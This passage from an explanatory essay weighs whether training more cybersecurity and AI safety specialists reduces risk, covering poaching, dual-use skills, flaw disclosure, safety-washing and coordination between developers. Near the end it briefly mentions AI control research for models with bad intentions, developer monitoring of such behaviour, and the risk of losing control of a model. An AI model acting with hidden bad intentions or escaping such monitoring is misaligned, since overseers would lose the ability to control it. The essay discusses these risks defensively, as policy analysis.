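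Training more people partly offsets poaching by making departing staff easier to replace. It works best for ordinary security jobs, where a bank can find another competent engineer, and badly for the senior people AI companies most want to hire. Money may help smaller firms more directly. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, the best subsidy for security would raise companies' investment in it by almost 11% on average and increase total economic output, whereas bailing out companies after an attack would reduce output. But the subsidy is for security in general, and the model doesn't examine training.

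### Skills that also help attackers

A person who can find a software flaw and repair it can also use it to break in. The National Security Agency, the largest employer of CyberCorps graduates, both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. If an intelligence agency keeps a flaw secret in order to exploit it, everyone else who runs the software remains exposed.

There appears to be no reliable count of trained defenders who later become criminals. A simple calculation shows how common they would have to be for training to do more harm than good. Let *b* be the harm that an honest graduate prevents and *h* the harm that a criminal one causes. Training breaks even when the share of graduates who turn to crime is:

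*b* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

Suppose each honest graduate prevents $100,000 of harm and each one who turns to crime causes $5 million. Ignoring its cost, training would then be worthwhile as long as fewer than about 2% of graduates became criminals. The limit is higher if some criminals would have learned the same skills elsewhere.

But if one person could cause $1 billion of harm, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they are a reason to base screening on what a course teaches. A general security course doesn't need to screen its students heavily. Background checks make much more sense for people who will learn exactly how a frontier developer protects its weights.

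Defenders can also unintentionally help attackers by publishing the flaws they find. Anderson and Moore cite research showing that when researchers publicly disclosed flaws, software vendors fixed them faster but attacks increased. The number of reported flaws declined over time.

They also describe an argument against disclosing flaws and issuing frequent patches. If a program contains very many flaws, removing one barely helps, while the announcement or patch shows attackers how to exploit unpatched systems. The argument fails if attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves, and a study of the FreeBSD operating system found that this was likely.

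This research is about 20 years old. AI tools have probably made rediscovery more likely since then, because attackers can search the same code with similar models. That strengthens the case for finding flaws first and makes it more important to fix them quickly. A specialist who publishes a thousand flaws that nobody has time to fix could easily do more harm than good.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

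*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to cause an accident and easier to sell, so its developer may earn more to spend on a more capable successor.

Making models safer could even increase total risk if it led a company to release more of them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and safety staff cut this to 1%. If the improvement persuades the company to release three models instead of one, the chance that at least one causes serious harm rises to about 3%, even though each model is safer.

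Blomquist and colleagues try to distinguish work that advances AI from work that doesn't. They think monitoring tools, safety tests, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls can be kept fairly separate from making models more capable. Alignment research, reliability improvements and ways to supervise very advanced AI are harder to separate. The objection therefore applies more to safety researchers than to most security staff.

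But even security staff can speed up the development of more dangerous models. If a company's policy requires strong security before it trains such a model, the engineers who provide that security also let the company start training sooner.

A respected safety team can also make a company look more responsible than it is, and may reassure customers, recruits and politicians even if managers ignore its advice. Blomquist and colleagues warn about "safety-washing", where companies describe advances in capability as progress on safety. Nobody appears to have measured how much safety staff speed up AI or discourage regulation, so this part of the objection rests on argument and the judgement of researchers such as Bengio.

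The main reply is that safety work at one developer can protect the users of every other developer's models. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Companies can keep a technique secret for a while, but AI researchers traditionally publish their work, and new methods tend to influence the whole field. If the safest developers make the discoveries and the others adopt them, the benefit could outweigh some extra speed.

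Irving's experience supports the idea that good methods spread, although the methods in his example were studied outside the companies. When his institute began research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it had bad intentions, no developer had such defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor for such behaviour. The institute's research may have contributed, but the companies also had their own reasons to act.

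Irving used to think most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take". Some research needs a company's computing power and full access to its best models, but he found far more scope for independent work than he expected. An independent researcher can publish a useful safety method without directly helping one company launch its next product.

This reply has limits, because a company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors get the results free, and security staff can't publish everything they know without helping thieves. Even if two careful developers adopt a method, that does little to reduce the risk from a third that ignores it.

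### Risks that specialists can and can't reduce directly

The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of risk. The entries are judgements based on how each risk works, since no study has measured them.

| Risk | Whose efforts matter most | What more specialists could do | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal model weights | The weakest developer | Apply known protections at every developer | Make a reluctant developer pay for them |
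| Attacks stop payments at many banks | Everyone who repairs shared software, and the main suppliers | Rank and repair flaws, secure suppliers | Make suppliers and small banks fund the work |
| A model helps terrorists make a pathogen | The developer with the weakest safeguards | Test and strengthen safeguards | Recall a model that anyone can already download |
| People lose control of a model | The best researchers, then the least careful developer | Develop methods and monitor models | Make every developer use the methods |
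| Developers race and neglect safety | All the leading developers and their governments | Measure the danger and check compliance | Make rivals agree to slow down |

More specialists could most plausibly reduce theft by ordinary criminals and attacks through shared software, because the protections are well understood and much of the work is applying them. The case is weaker for loss of control, where progress depends on discoveries that may not come. For biological attacks, good safeguards at the leading developers may only delay the risk, since downloadable models are, by one estimate, about four months behind theirs.

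Competitive racing is different because the useful action is to hold back. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of public goods to AI. One capable country could solve the technical problem of controlling an advanced AI for everyone, just as one country could deflect an asteroid. Avoiding a race requires several rivals to hold back at once, as avoiding the use of nuclear weapons does, and that usually takes treaties or strong norms.

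A company with excellent safety staff still faces pressure from competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they would without rivals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic proposed allowing weaker safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. One careless developer could therefore lead others to lower their standards, even if they employed many specialists.

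Specialists can still make agreements easier to reach. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to collectively contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the catastrophe. Evaluators might reduce that kind of uncertainty for AI if they could show more precisely when a model becomes dangerous. Better verification of how rivals use their chips would also help.

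Some specialists already influence policy in this way. In his first days at the institute, Irving helped get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. The promises were voluntary, so accurate wording couldn't make a company keep them.

Mengesha also proposes a public register in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record what they would do in particular emergencies. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans, such as two companies each relying on the other to shut something down. The register would need specialists who understand how a failure at one organisation affects the rest, which is a different skill from protecting a single company.

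There would be few of these jobs, and the people in them would need others to act on their advice. According to Transformer, the US testing centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but AI companies and the rest of the federal government have no legal duty to listen to them.
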